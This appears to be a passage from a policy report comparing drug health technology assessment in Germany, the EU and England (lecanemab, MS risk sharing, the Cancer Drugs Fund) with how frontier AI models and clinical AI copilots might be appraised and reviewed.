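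Donanemab got the same rating in April 2026. In *Neue Medikamente zur Alzheimer-Therapie* (2026), the patient organisation Deutsche Alzheimer Gesellschaft said it was "irritiert" (puzzled and annoyed) by a procedure in which a European agency approves two drugs and a German committee then finds no added benefit in either. The two bodies had answered different questions, but the complaint is understandable. If the company withdraws a drug over its price, patients lose a treatment that the licensing regulator judged to do more good than harm.

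Germany can let companies sell first because most of the damage from a disappointing drug is financial, and the regulator has already checked its safety. An IQWiG representative explained at a Science Media Center (2025) briefing that the negotiated price applies retroactively from six months after launch, so insurers get back some of what they overpaid. A government could not undo a cyberattack in the same way, so an AI appraisal body that copied the German timetable would have to assess severe risks before release and could leave only the assessment of benefit until afterwards.

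### Why so many drugs fail to prove a benefit

Lecanemab's result is the most common one. In *New drugs: where did we go wrong and what can we do better?* (2019), Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser of IQWiG reviewed the 216 drugs the institute assessed from 2011 to 2017. For 58% of them, the evidence did not prove an added benefit over standard care. A quarter had a considerable or major added benefit. In psychiatry and neurology, only one of 18 drugs showed any added benefit.

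"Not proven" can mean that a good trial found no difference, or that nobody ran a suitable trial. The law treats both the same way because the company has to prove the benefit. Drug companies object that a useful medicine can fail on a technicality, and for some drugs they are probably right. But if missing evidence counted in a drug's favour, companies would have an incentive to avoid the trials most likely to show no benefit. Similarly, an AI tester who finds no dangerous capability in a week may have a safe model or may have had too little time, so an appraisal body would need a rule about who has the burden of proof.

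Many of the disputes concern the comparator. A company usually plans one large international trial to satisfy licensing regulators, and may compare its drug with a placebo or with a treatment that German doctors have stopped using. It can ask the G-BA for advice before planning the trial, but standard treatment may change before the results arrive. The G-BA also divides patients into groups with different comparators, as it did for lecanemab, and a trial may cover one group well and another barely.

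Other disputes concern surrogate outcomes, measurements that stand in for survival or wellbeing. Blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes, and tumour size on a scan is one for how long a patient will live. Surrogates give results sooner and in smaller trials, but they can be misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats linked to sudden death. In a later trial, patients on these drugs were more likely to die than patients on a placebo.

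German assessors look for effects on survival, symptoms, side effects and quality of life. IQWiG accepts a surrogate outcome if earlier trials show that a drug's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the outcome that matters to patients. It looks for a very strong correlation between the two effects across trials, with the lower end of the confidence interval at 0.85 or above. Few surrogates meet this standard. Cancer drug makers often rely on progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies. They argue that patients value a delay in the disease for its own sake and that survival data can take years to collect. The G-BA has generally been reluctant to count a delay as a benefit if it appears only on a scan.

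Amyloid is another surrogate. The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because the drug cleared amyloid from the brain. The agency had not yet considered the main trial's results on memory and daily life. Clearing amyloid would not have been enough for the German rating.

Most tests of frontier models also measure surrogates. A model's score in a practice hacking exercise stands in for the damage people could do with the model, and few studies have measured both. IQWiG's requirement would be hard to meet because nobody can ethically run trials of real attacks. An appraisal body would have to accept weaker evidence than IQWiG does and grade its findings as less certain.

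The law also overrides the evidence in some cases. If a drug treats a rare disease, its added benefit counts as proven until its annual sales pass €30 million, and the G-BA decides only how large the benefit is. Antibiotics held in reserve for resistant infections are treated even more favourably. G-BA's *Tagesordnung 58. Sitzung des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses* (2026), an agenda for a November meeting, notes that the committee does not rate the benefit of the tuberculosis drug pretomanid and decides only what is needed for its proper use. Parliament wrote these exceptions into law because it wanted companies to keep developing such drugs, so the assessors did not have to distort the evidence to reach the result politicians wanted.

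### One European report on the evidence

Until recently, agencies across Europe assessed the same trials of the same drugs separately. EU Regulation 2021/2282 introduced joint clinical assessment, in which national agencies write one shared report on the clinical evidence. It has applied since 12 January 2025 to new cancer drugs and to advanced therapies, such as gene and cell treatments. According to *Countdown to JCA* (Malmenas, 2026), it extends to selected high-risk medical devices from June 2026, medicines for rare diseases from January 2028 and all other new medicines by 2030.

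The process runs alongside the European Medicines Agency's licensing review:

1. Each country states which patients, comparators and outcomes matter for its own decision.
2. The countries' joint Coordination Group combines these requests into one list of questions, and the company submits a dossier that answers them.
3. An agency from one country assesses the dossier, and an agency from another acts as co-assessor. Patients and clinicians comment.
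4. The Coordination Group endorses the report, and the European Commission checks that the agencies followed the procedure and publishes it.
5. Each country takes the report into account and makes its own decision on added benefit, price and funding.

According to Citeline's *HTA Regulation*, EU guidance requires assessors to describe the evidence in their report without reaching definitive conclusions or interfering in national decisions. For example, they can write that a trial was too small to show an effect on survival, but not that the drug has a minor added benefit or that a country should pay for it.

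Differences between countries can affect the joint assessment, as two lung cancer drugs show. *The EU Joint Clinical Assessment in practice*, an article by three industry consultants for pharmaphorum, compares the reports on them. Lurbinectedin had a narrow licensed use, so a single question covered every country's needs, and the company's trial provided direct evidence on it. For tarlatamab, countries disagreed about which patients should get a second course of platinum chemotherapy, so the assessors had to cover four patient groups and seven questions. The company had trial data for some of these questions, but for the others it had to compare results across separate trials, and the assessors considered that evidence much less certain.

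The assessors also rejected one of the company's comparisons for tarlatamab. Before patients were randomised, doctors had chosen which of three older drugs each would get if assigned to the control group. The company compared everyone on tarlatamab with only those control patients who got topotecan. That broke the randomisation, because doctors may have picked topotecan for a particular kind of patient. The assessors instead compared only the patients in each group for whom doctors had chosen topotecan in advance, which made the comparison fair but smaller. Without this assessment, every national agency would have had to find the flaw for itself.

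### Six reports so far

The first report covered tovorafenib (Ojemda), Ipsen's drug for a brain tumour that mainly affects children. Ireland's agency was the assessor and IQWiG the co-assessor. According to Barbuto's *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (2026), the agencies had started 18 assessments by late June 2026, of which one was complete, three had stopped early and 14 were under way. The two lung cancer reports followed in July. On 1 December, Redacción Médica's *Europa guía su evaluación de tecnologías sanitarias* (2026) reported that the sixth report, on a treatment for ovarian cancer, had been published.

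Six is a small number after almost two years, but an assessment cannot finish much before the drug gets its licence, and licensing often takes more than a year. The workload is about to grow. When it adopted its plan, the Coordination Group expected to start about 50 assessments of medicines in 2026, according to CEORL-HNS's *Health Technology Assessment*.

The first report met its main deadline, under which the EU's Coordination Group must endorse a report within 30 days of the drug's licence. Tovorafenib was licensed on 20 April 2026, and the group endorsed the report on 30 April. The Commission finished its procedural check on 19 May and published the report on 9 June, 50 days after the licence, according to its *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026). The report came too late for Germany, where the drug had been on sale since May and the national assessment had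 already begun. Germany also opened its assessments of the two lung cancer drugs on 1 July, a week before the EU reports on them came out.

The joint report on tovorafenib did not save Germany much work either. Because the drug treats a rare disease, the G-BA assessed it itself instead of asking IQWiG. The company had no trial with a control group and had compared its patients statistically with patients from another study. The German assessors rejected that comparison, according to pharmaphorum, and relied mainly on the company's single-group trial, using more recent data than the joint report had. In November the committee rated the added benefit as non-quantifiable. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelbewertung* (2026) describes this as the G-BA's first decision to draw on a joint assessment. Since the law already treated the benefit as proven, the case reveals little about how much weight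 the committee will give a joint report when the benefit is in question.

Beate Wieseler, IQWiG's head of drug assessment, said in the institute's *A significant step in the new EU HTA process* (2026) that the first report demonstrated "that the new EU HTA process works". The report did show that agencies from two countries can write an assessment that the others will endorse. It is harder to judge whether the process saves time or gets drugs to patients sooner. In July 2026 Pharmaceutical Technology found that only Germany had begun a national assessment of tovorafenib, and that the practical benefit to Ipsen was hard to see.

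Companies complain mainly about the number of questions. *EU Joint Clinical Assessment in Oncology*, a review of the first 18 months, found that differences between countries' comparators were a recurring theme and that demands on manufacturers had increased. Malmenas advises companies to start preparing a dossier at least 20 months before they submit it. *The Template, Not the Exception* (2026), an essay on the tovorafenib report, makes a more fundamental criticism. It describes the assessment as an audit against methodological guidance whose scientific validity is disputed, and argues that the outcome was foreseeable from the design of the system. Companies are supposed to know the criteria in advance, so a foreseeable outcome is not a fault. But if the guidance is wrong, a joint assessment repeats the mistake in every country at once, whereas separate agencies might have caught it.

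Patients contribute to the reports, although it is hard to tell how much difference they make. Two carers and several clinical experts contributed to the tarlatamab assessment. The published report records that the assessors considered their views, but gives little detail on how those views affected the choice of questions.

### Sharing tests without sharing decisions

Several countries can share the technical work and still decide differently, if each helps set the questions and none has to accept another's values. Governments that test frontier models could divide the work this way. One government might want to know how much a model helps an amateur attacker compared with a search engine, and another how much it adds beyond models that anyone can already download. They could answer both questions in a joint report, and each could then decide how much risk to accept.

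Separate national decisions cause fewer problems for medicines than they would for AI. If Germany pays for lecanemab and England does not, the consequences fall mostly on German insurers and English patients. If one country allows the release of a model that another considers too dangerous, people in the first country can use it to attack computers in the second. Both governments would have the same evidence, but the second country's decision against release would give it little protection.

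## Review after use: multiple sclerosis drugs and the Cancer Drugs Fund

An HTA body often has to judge a new drug on trials that lasted two or three years, although patients may take the drug for decades. A second appraisal lets the body correct its mistakes, but NICE seldom does one. In the written parliamentary answer *Cancer*, the health minister Baroness Merron (2026) described the reappraisal of cancer drugs after managed access as one of the "limited circumstances" in which NICE routinely re-evaluates a decision. Two English schemes, one for multiple sclerosis and one for cancer, show what happened when the NHS paid for drugs before it had good evidence for them.

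### The multiple sclerosis deal

Multiple sclerosis (MS) damages the nervous system. Most patients start with relapses, attacks that come and go, and later become steadily more disabled. Trials in the 1990s showed that three brands of beta interferon (Avonex, Betaferon and Rebif) and glatiramer acetate (Copaxone) reduced relapses by about 30% over two to three years. Palace, Duddy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing the long-term effectiveness of interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* that the trials gave weaker evidence about disability and could not show the drugs' long-term effects.

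In January 2002 NICE refused to recommend the multiple sclerosis drugs because they cost too much for their likely health benefit. *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* (Pickin, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes considerable opposition from patients, doctors and manufacturers. NICE suggested that the Department of Health and the four companies find a cost-effective way to supply the drugs. The neurologist Gavin Giovannoni, in *The unintended consequences of NICE*, calls the resulting scheme "a political solution" to protect NICE from a legal challenge. He has been a paid adviser to several of the manufacturers, but politics clearly played a part. Some local NHS bodies had been paying for the drugs but most had not, so a patient's treatment depended on where they lived.

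Under the deal, the NHS paid for the drugs from May 2002 while researchers followed patients for ten years. Every two years, analysts would compare the patients' disability with a target. If the result was worse than the target by more than an agreed margin, the price would fall so that the NHS paid no more than £36,000 per QALY. The Pharma Letter's *UK Department of Health's 'money back' deal for MS drugs questioned* puts the margin at 20%. For example, if a drug cost an extra £18,000 but added a quarter of a QALY instead of the expected half, the extra cost would have to fall to £9,000. Prices could also rise if patients did better than expected, according to *Committee discussion*, from NICE's later review of the drugs.

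Doctors measured disability on the Expanded Disability Status Scale, which runs from 0 (a normal examination) to 10 (death from MS). At 6, a patient needs a stick to walk 100 metres. Analysts converted these into quality-of-life scores, because a one-point change matters more at some levels than at others. By April 2005, 71 specialist centres had prescribed the drugs to 6,577 patients, and 5,560 of those patients had joined the monitoring study.

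The study had no control group. Pickin and colleagues explain that many patients and doctors would not have accepted a trial in which some patients went untreated, because the drugs already reduced relapses. The companies would not accept a trial that compared their products with each other. The analysts had to predict how patients would have fared without the drugs, using old records of untreated patients from London, Ontario.

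### A bad result and an unchanged price

The first results came out in December 2009, more than seven years after the scheme began. *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme* (Boggild, Palace and colleagues, 2009) reported that after two years the patients' disability was worse than predicted, and even worse than the records suggested it would have been without treatment. Taken at face value, the results meant that the drugs did nothing for disability and the NHS was greatly overpaying for them.

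But the result depended heavily on the assumptions. The main analysis gave a score of 113%, where a positive number meant that patients did worse than predicted. Other reasonable ways of handling the same data gave anything from −72% to 156%. The lowest figure came from dropping a "no improvement" rule for patients' starting scores. The Ontario records were part of the problem, because the researchers there had smoothed them, which ruled out any improvement in a patient's disability. Real patients' disability fluctuates, and in the data that Pickin and colleagues analysed, 1,195 patients had got worse on average and 913 had got better.

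Boggild and colleagues concluded that it was too early to judge whether the drugs were cost-effective, and prices did not fall. Scrip's *Problems with risk-sharing study must not deter future collaborations* (2010) quotes critics who called the scheme "a costly failure" and "a fiasco", although its headline defends the general idea of risk sharing. McCabe, Chilcott and colleagues (2010) titled their paper *Continuing the multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme is unjustified*. Several of them had worked on the scheme's monitoring in its early years.

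The drug companies' role in the scheme was also a reason for concern. The Department of Health and the four companies split the central costs into five equal shares, so the companies paid 80% of the cost of collecting and analysing the data on their own drugs. They also had a role in governing the scheme. When the monitoring contract came up for renewal, the original team, led from Sheffield, did not bid because it was unhappy with the terms for data access and publication, and a contract research organisation took over. As safeguards, an independent scientific group approved the analysis plan, and company representatives attended its meetings only as observers.

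After the first results, the analysts replaced the Ontario records with data on 978 untreated patients from British Columbia and added a second statistical model. The drugs looked much better in the new analysis. The table shows the results for patients with the relapsing-remitting form of the disease, for whom the scheme had set its price rule.

| Analysis | Untreated comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
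| Two years, published 2009 | Ontario | Disability worse than without treatment |
| Six years, published 2015 | British Columbia | Loss of quality of life 42% smaller than without treatment |
| Ten years, published 2018 | British Columbia | Loss of quality of life 24% or 31% smaller, depending on the model |

Duddy and Palace report in *The UK Risk-Sharing Scheme for interferon-beta and glatiramer acetate in multiple sclerosis* that, for the six-year analysis, the drugs had to reduce the loss of quality of life by 38% to be cost-effective. The drugs met this target, but their benefit faded with time. After ten years, across all 4,862 patients in the main analysis, the estimated reduction in disability was 28% in one model and only 7% in the other. The second figure rose to 24% when the analysts let the rate of decline vary over time. They also estimated that treatment delayed the need for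 a walking stick by about four years.

Palace and colleagues also reanalysed the first two years using one of the new models. They estimated that patients with relapsing-remitting disease lost 72% less quality of life than they would have without treatment. The 2009 analysis of the same period had suggested that patients did worse with treatment than without it, so changing the comparator and method reversed the result.

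The new comparator was probably better, because the model based on it accurately reproduced the ten-year outcomes of untreated patients in Wales. If the price had been halved in 2009 based on the Ontario records, that could therefore have been a mistake. But the analysts changed the comparator after an unfavourable result, while the manufacturers were paying most of the cost of collecting and analysing the data, so critics understandably distrusted the change. The companies also kept their prices for years while nobody could say whether the drugs were worth them.

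Prices eventually came down. When the scheme ended, NICE appraised the drugs again and preferred the scheme's data to the original trials because the scheme had covered a longer period and ordinary NHS patients. NICE's draft guidance recommended only Extavia, a newer brand of beta interferon. Pharmaceutical Processing World (2018) reported that the makers of Copaxone, Avonex and Rebif then cut their prices, which allowed NICE to recommend those drugs too. PharmiWeb's *NICE issues guidance on disease modifying therapies for multiple sclerosis* (2018) reported that NICE refused Betaferon. Extavia and Betaferon are the same drug, so the difference must have been the price. The cuts came 16 years after the deal and owed more to NICE's power to refuse a drug than to the scheme's price rule.

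Meanwhile, NICE appraised several newer MS drugs by comparing them with the older ones, on the assumption that the scheme had made the older ones cost-effective. Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme* called this the most striking revelation in the debate. Suppose that, compared with no drug treatment, an old drug costs £60,000 more and adds one QALY, which is far too expensive by NICE's standards, while a new drug costs £64,000 more and adds 1.2 QALYs. The new drug easily passes when compared with the old one, with an ICER of £20,000, but its ICER compared with no drug treatment is about £53,000. An AI appraisal body would make the same mistake if it judged each new model only by how much more dangerous it was than the last one released.

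### The Cancer Drugs Fund before 2016

The government set up the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2010 to pay for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected as poor value or had not yet appraised. According to *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?*, it was meant to be temporary, until ministers introduced a new way of pricing medicines. They shelved that plan, and the fund's annual spending rose from £200 million in 2011/12 to over £400 million in 2014/15. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Cancer Drugs Fund* (2015) reports that the fund had spent £968 million and approved 74,380 patients by March 2015. In 2014/15 it overspent its budget by 48%.

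*Do patient access schemes for high cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* (Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues, 2017) examined the clinical benefit of the drugs that the Cancer Drugs Fund paid for. In January 2015 the fund covered 29 drugs for 47 uses. Trials showed a statistically significant gain in survival for only 18 of the 47 uses, with a median gain of 3.1 months. Nine of the 47 met the European oncology society's standard for clinical benefit, and 23 met the more generous American one.

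The National Audit Office's figures imply that the fund spent about £13,000 per patient. To meet the £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY that NICE normally accepted in those years, the drugs had to give each patient, on average, the equivalent of five to eight months in full health. This is only a rough test, because NICE was more lenient with some treatments for people near the end of life, and a drug can relieve symptoms without extending life. Still, it is hard to believe the fund as a whole gave good value. King's College London's *Cancer Drugs Fund failed to deliver meaningful value to patients and society* adds that some patients may have suffered side effects unnecessarily.

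According to Cancer World's *Cancer drugs*, the fund also failed to monitor patients' outcomes, although some patients praised it for giving them hope and access to drugs for rare conditions. The NHS therefore learned very little about whether the drugs worked in practice, despite spending £1.3 billion.

NHS England, which ran the fund, did try to remove drugs from it. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Drug Cull By NHS Sparks Demands For NICE Reform* reports that NHS England cut 16 on grounds of clinical benefit and cost, to the dismay of the industry association. Renaud-Komiya (2015) reported in March that three drugs due to be removed would stay at least temporarily because their makers had appealed.

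### Managed access since 2016

In July 2016 NICE took over deciding which drugs the Cancer Drugs Fund would cover. The new fund has rules for removing drugs as well as admitting them, whereas the old one only had rules for admitting them, according to Citeline's *UK Cancer Drugs Fund Reforms Get Cautious Welcome, But More Needed*. NICE also began reappraising 35 drugs left over from the old fund. Citeline's *NICE Reassessing Old CDF Drugs On Value-For-Money Basis* reported that, early in that process, NICE provisionally rejected three and accepted two after their makers offered lower prices.

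A drug can now enter managed access if NICE cannot yet recommend it for routine use but more data might plausibly justify recommending it. If NICE rejects the drug after a second appraisal, patients already taking it can continue, but the NHS no longer routinely funds it for new patients.

Most drugs pass the second appraisal. NHS England's *Impact of the Cancer Drugs Fund (CDF) in Improving Cancer Survival* (2022) gave the first substantial count, and National Health Executive, a magazine for NHS managers, gave a later one when the fund reached 100,000 patients. Two consultancies have published more recent studies. Afsardeir's *Bridging the Uncertainty* covered all cancers over about three years, and Adkins, Greaves and Harris's *Trends and Drivers for in Cancer Drugs Fund Use* covered the most common type of lung cancer over ten years.

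| Source | Period | Reappraised | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England | July 2016 to late 2022 | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| National Health Executive | July 2016 to the 100,000th patient | 33 | 28 (85%) |
| Afsardeir | February 2022 to March 2025 | 24 | 23 (96%) |
| Adkins and colleagues (lung cancer only) | June 2016 to June 2026 | 13 | 13 (100%) |

Merron told Parliament in February 2026 that NICE had recommended 96% of the medicines it reappraised after managed access, but did not say which years the figure covered. The rate over the Cancer Drugs Fund's whole history is almost certainly lower, because five of the first 33 cancer drugs did not enter routine use.

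NICE originally planned to reappraise a drug within about two years. Afsardeir found that the median time from entering the Cancer Drugs Fund to routine funding was 43.6 months, partly because the reappraisals were slow. For lung cancer drugs, the average time between the original guidance and the guidance after reappraisal was 35.8 months, with a range from about one year to more than six. An AI appraisal body could not work at this pace, because developers often replace a model long before three years have passed.

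A pass rate of 96% could mean that NICE chooses promising drugs and later data confirm its choices. Afsardeir's findings partly support this, since the gains in survival and QALYs that companies submitted were broadly similar when drugs entered and left the Fund. The early predictions therefore seem to have been fairly accurate. But these are the companies' own figures, and NICE recommended almost all of the drugs even though substantial uncertainties remained in 19 of the 24 reappraisals.

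Waiting helps with only some kinds of uncertainty. Three more years of a running trial will show how many patients survive, but won't supply a comparison with the treatment NHS doctors actually use if the trial never included it. For four of the 16 lung cancer drugs that entered the fund, the trials submitted to NICE had no control group. Afsardeir lists the lack of good comparative evidence among the problems that commonly remained when drugs left the fund.

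The second appraisal can also correct a recommendation without withdrawing it, which a count of approvals misses. In Afsardeir's study, it narrowed the group of eligible patients for five drugs. It can also lead to a lower price. NICE at first refused osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, as an initial treatment for advanced disease. According to NHS England, data collected while the fund paid for a later-stage use encouraged the company to renegotiate, and NHS patients then got the drug earlier in their illness.

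### Why agencies rarely withdraw a drug

Withdrawals are also uncommon outside England. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*, a study of the cancer drug bevacizumab, found few examples of agencies withdrawing a medicine for uncertain efficacy after a conditional approval. *Should Canada adopt managed access agreements in Canada for expensive drugs?* reports that payers worry most about the tendency of temporary decisions under these agreements to become permanent.

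One reason is that patients are already taking the drug. *What influences the outcome of active disinvestment processes in healthcare?*, a study of five attempts to stop funding a treatment, notes that people find it far less acceptable to take a treatment away than never to have offered it. Temporary funding therefore improves a company's chances of keeping its drug funded. NICE partly avoids this problem by letting existing patients continue, as it did with Betaferon. This is humane and makes refusal easier, but the NHS keeps paying for a drug judged to be poor value.

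Weak data also make it harder to act against a drug that is already in use. Upsetting patients and fighting a manufacturer require strong justification, so when the data can support either side, the easiest decision is to leave things as they are. Evidence from routine care is often poor. In the MS study, 28% of the patients who had been enrolled for at least three years had no later annual review on record when Pickin and colleagues did their analysis.

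Often nobody is responsible for reassessing a drug once it is in use. *Is It Time to Commit to a Process to Re-Evaluate Oncology Drugs?* examined Canadian reviews of cancer drugs from 2017 to 2021 using three tests of certainty, such as whether the main trial measured survival as its primary outcome. About a third of the positive recommendations met none of the three. Even a formal scheme may not specify how its results will affect later decisions. The Canadian study of managed access cites a review of medical device schemes that found most had no such rule set in advance.

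### The case for paying early

Defenders of these schemes argue that the alternative is usually a refusal. NHS England says that without the 2016 reforms NICE would have turned down several lung cancer drugs for NHS use, including selpercatinib, crizotinib and sotorasib. By early 2024 the new fund had registered about 102,000 patients, according to NHS England's *Cancer Drugs Fund activity update Q4 2023-24*.

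That total overstates what managed access has done, because the fund also pays for drugs that NICE has provisionally recommended, so that patients do not have to wait for final guidance. In the six months to September 2024, this early funding covered 1,180 of the 3,263 new patients in NHS England's figures. Those patients got their treatment sooner, but nobody was using the early funding to resolve doubts about whether the drugs worked.

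The schemes can also produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. The MS study collected more than 42,000 patient-years of data, and no company could have run a ten-year trial with an untreated group. Some critics fear that conditional funding encourages companies to do less research before launch. *Closing the Gaps to Timely Patient Access* replies that international regulators decide how much evidence a company needs for a licence, so a payer that asks for more data afterwards raises the standard. I expect this to hold only where the payer enforces the request, and the old Cancer Drugs Fund did not collect the data it needed.

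*An evaluation of managed access agreements in England based on stakeholder experience* records concerns about the expense and administrative work involved. Richard Sullivan, who co-wrote the 2017 study, asked in LSHTM's *England's Cancer Drugs Fund 'failed to deliver meaningful value to patients'* why cancer drugs should be treated this way when other medicines are not. NHS England has since set up an Innovative Medicines Fund with another £340 million, which partly answers his objection. The drug industry complains that some drugs did not need the wait. Jordan, writing for the industry's trade association in *Could more medicines be recommended for routine commissioning*, argues that NICE could have sent more of them straight to routine funding. The high pass rate gives her argument some support, although NICE could not have known in advance which drugs would pass.

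### When review works

Review worked best when someone clearly owned the data. The MS Trust, a charity, owned the MS scheme's data, and the study continued through a change of contractor. The study had at least nine years of follow-up for 77% of the patients in its main analysis, an impressive share for routine care. The owner also has to let independent researchers use and publish the data. Pickin and colleagues support risk-sharing schemes only if the research is independent of the parties to the deal.

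A fixed review date matters because the manufacturer is still paid during a delay, and without a deadline the agency can always wait for better data. The MS scheme was supposed to produce an analysis every two years, but the first took more than seven years to publish. Cancer Drugs Fund reviews also run late, but the funding is temporary, so NICE eventually has to make a decision.

The consequence also has to be settled before the results arrive, while nobody knows whom it will hurt. The study of attempts to stop funding recommends securing support for withdrawal before the first patient starts treatment. The MS scheme had a price rule, but the rule depended on a comparison that failed its first test, and the old price stayed in place while the analysts looked for a better one. In the Cancer Drugs Fund, a company needs a new recommendation to keep selling to new NHS patients on ordinary terms,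 so it has a strong reason to produce data or cut its price. If approval of an AI model had no end date, its developer would benefit from every inconclusive review, as the MS drug manufacturers did.

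## The study NICE commissioned on frontier AI in healthcare

The multiple sclerosis drugs kept the same active ingredients throughout the ten-year scheme, so late evidence still applied to the product on sale. Software may change in that time, and earlier evidence may no longer apply to it. The AI tools that NICE has assessed so far have typically used fixed algorithms, for example to help doctors read scans. NICE expects to have to assess tools built on general-purpose AI models soon, and it commissioned a study of whether its methods would be adequate. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the difficulties are familiar, but that the risk of hospitals ending up with something different from what the committee had appraised is higher.

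The four authors work at the University of Sheffield for the Decision Support Unit, which does research and training for NICE. NICE paid for the study but does not have to follow it. The authors read 37 documents in full, including 17 guidance and policy papers and 18 peer-reviewed studies. Regulators and policy bodies had written a lot about AI that changes after launch, but few researchers had measured its effects on patients. The study is therefore mostly informed judgement about appraisals that NICE has not yet carried out.

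The university's website has two versions of the study. The suggested citation in the earlier one misspells Hill as "Haill", which the later one corrects. The executive summary and its 12 recommendations are the same in both.

### A service instead of a fixed product

The University of Sheffield's project brief, *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)*, defines frontier AI by capability, as AI policy papers usually do. The study instead defines it as AI technology whose effects on care, costs and risk depend on how a hospital sets it up and supervises it, and which can change in meaningful ways after launch. The study describes such a technology as an evolving service.

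Size and novelty do not matter under this definition. Hill and colleagues describe a locally installed program that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, answers yes or no, and rarely changes. They would not usually call it frontier AI, however good it was. A modest model that its vendor adjusted every week might qualify. The definition is sensible for NICE because it identifies products for which old evidence may stop applying. But it also means the study's findings are about products built around AI models, and only indirectly about the models themselves.

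The study's main example is an AI "copilot" inside a hospital's electronic patient records. It can draft notes, summarise a patient's history and prepare follow-up actions. Epic Systems, a large supplier of record software, has already built tools of this kind into its product. The same copilot can pose different risks to patients depending on how a hospital sets it up. One hospital might let it read only the notes from today's visit and require a doctor to approve every line, while another might let it read the whole record and book tests by itself.

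The copilot can also change after NICE has appraised it. Hill and colleagues identify five routes, illustrated here with invented examples:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The underlying model | The vendor switches to a newer model |
| The information it uses | The hospital connects it to different treatment guidelines |
| Its instructions and templates | The vendor asks for shorter discharge summaries |
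| Its safety controls | The vendor relaxes a filter that blocked suggestions about doses |
| Its place in the work | The hospital lets doctors accept a whole note with one click |

Only the new model would probably get a new version number. Hospital staff could make some of the other changes without telling the vendor or NICE.

### Evidence decay

Hill and colleagues use the term "evidence decay" for good evidence losing its relevance because the product has changed. For example, a sound trial of the copilot might describe a system that no hospital runs any more.

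A small change to a product can reverse the verdict on it. Suppose a hospital pays £200,000 a year for a copilot that drafts 100,000 notes, and each draft saves a doctor two minutes. That adds up to 3,333 hours a year, worth £250,000 if a doctor's time is valued at £75 an hour. Then the vendor changes the template without changing the version number. Nobody reports a fault, but doctors need another 30 seconds to check each note. The time saved falls to 2,500 hours, worth £187,500, which is less than the hospital pays for the copilot.

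All medical evidence ages to some extent. As doctors adopt new treatments, the comparator in an old trial falls out of use, and the patients change too. NICE can at least assume that a medicine has stayed the same, but a copilot can change as well as the setting it is used in.

Hill and colleagues suggest that NICE time its reviews of the guidance partly by the risk that the system's behaviour has changed. A review every three years would waste effort if nothing had changed, and would come almost three years late if something important had changed in the first month. The evidence could even be out of date before the guidance came out, because a vendor that updated its product monthly would change it about six times in the 28 weeks that the main stages of a medicine's appraisal can take.

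NICE would then have to define a significant change. If the rules are too strict, vendors have a reason to make changes quietly or label them as minor. If the rules are too loose, a vendor can alter the product's value without any scrutiny. The authors do not think anyone can list every change that might matter. They propose a short list of changes that would always prompt a review:

- a new intended use or new claims about the product
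- a different group of patients or a different setting
- a new role in patients' care, or more freedom to act without approval
- a major new connection to other software
- a change to the safety controls

A review would also follow problems seen in practice, such as new safety concerns, poor results in one group of patients, or a clear change in the use of staff and money. The proposal needs this because the list depends on someone declaring a change, and errors can rise without any declaration.

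A review trigger is of little use without a budget for monitoring, because someone has to look for the change that would set it off. NICE's older guidance often promised a review after a set period, but Hill and colleagues note that NICE carried out relatively few of these reviews. They also point out that hospitals' routine data can go unanalysed, so NICE may not know whether there is new evidence until someone has done a lot of work.

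### Comparators, accuracy and local conditions

It is harder to identify what a copilot replaces than what a new blood-pressure tablet replaces. The comparator could be a doctor typing notes, a secretary, ordinary dictation software or a rival AI product, and each would give a different estimate of the benefit. The copilot may also change who does what. If nurses take over work that doctors used to do, an appraisal has to compare two ways of running a clinic, and some of the difference will have nothing to do with the software. Hill and colleagues want NICE to make companies justify the comparator explicitly at the scoping stage.

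Accuracy is also a poor guide to what a tool does for patients. Suppose one copilot makes a serious error in four of every 100 notes but highlights the passages it is unsure of, so doctors catch three of the four. Another makes a serious error in two of every 100, but its notes read so smoothly that doctors catch neither. The second copilot makes half as many errors but leaves twice as many in patients' records. The study therefore recommends appraising the AI and its users together.

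Errors can be harder to catch when an AI system handles several steps in a row. The NICE-commissioned study describes a system for online urgent care that researchers examined in 500 real consultations. Several AI agents took the patient's history, wrote the notes, suggested diagnoses and proposed treatment before a clinician reviewed the result. A symptom missed in the history could therefore distort every later step.

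Results from one hospital may not hold in another, because performance depends on the quality of local data, the computer systems, staffing and training. Savings are uncertain too. Evaluations of AI note-takers have reported less administrative work and less work after hours, but the hospital saves money only if it can use the freed time for something else. A diagnostic tool can raise costs by sending more patients for tests. NICE would need evidence on performance and costs from ordinary NHS sites, which one trial in a well-equipped teaching hospital would not provide.

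### Old problems and new ones

Hill and colleagues do not claim that frontier AI creates a whole new set of problems for HTA. NICE has always had to deal with uncertainty, changing comparators and differences between hospitals. It has also appraised services whose results depend on who delivers them. When a hospital reorganises its stroke care, for instance, small differences in staffing can decide whether the change works.

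According to the study, frontier AI differs from most treatments in two ways. It routinely changes, whereas most treatments change only in exceptional cases. Its changes are also harder to see, because they can happen in small steps, in several parts of the system, without an announced new version.

The hidden changes seem the more serious problem, because a committee that does not know the product has changed will do nothing, and hospitals will go on relying on guidance about a different system. When a committee knows its evidence is weak, it can ask for more, set conditions or refuse. Stricter versions of NICE's existing rules would help with comparators and differences between sites, but not with hidden changes.

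### What the authors recommend

The study's 12 recommendations fall into three tiers according to how easily NICE could adopt them.

| Feasibility | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| High, in the near term | Make companies justify the comparator; reflect updates, changing use and monitoring costs in economic models; appraise the AI together with its users; require clearer disclosure of intended uses, limitations and uncertainty |
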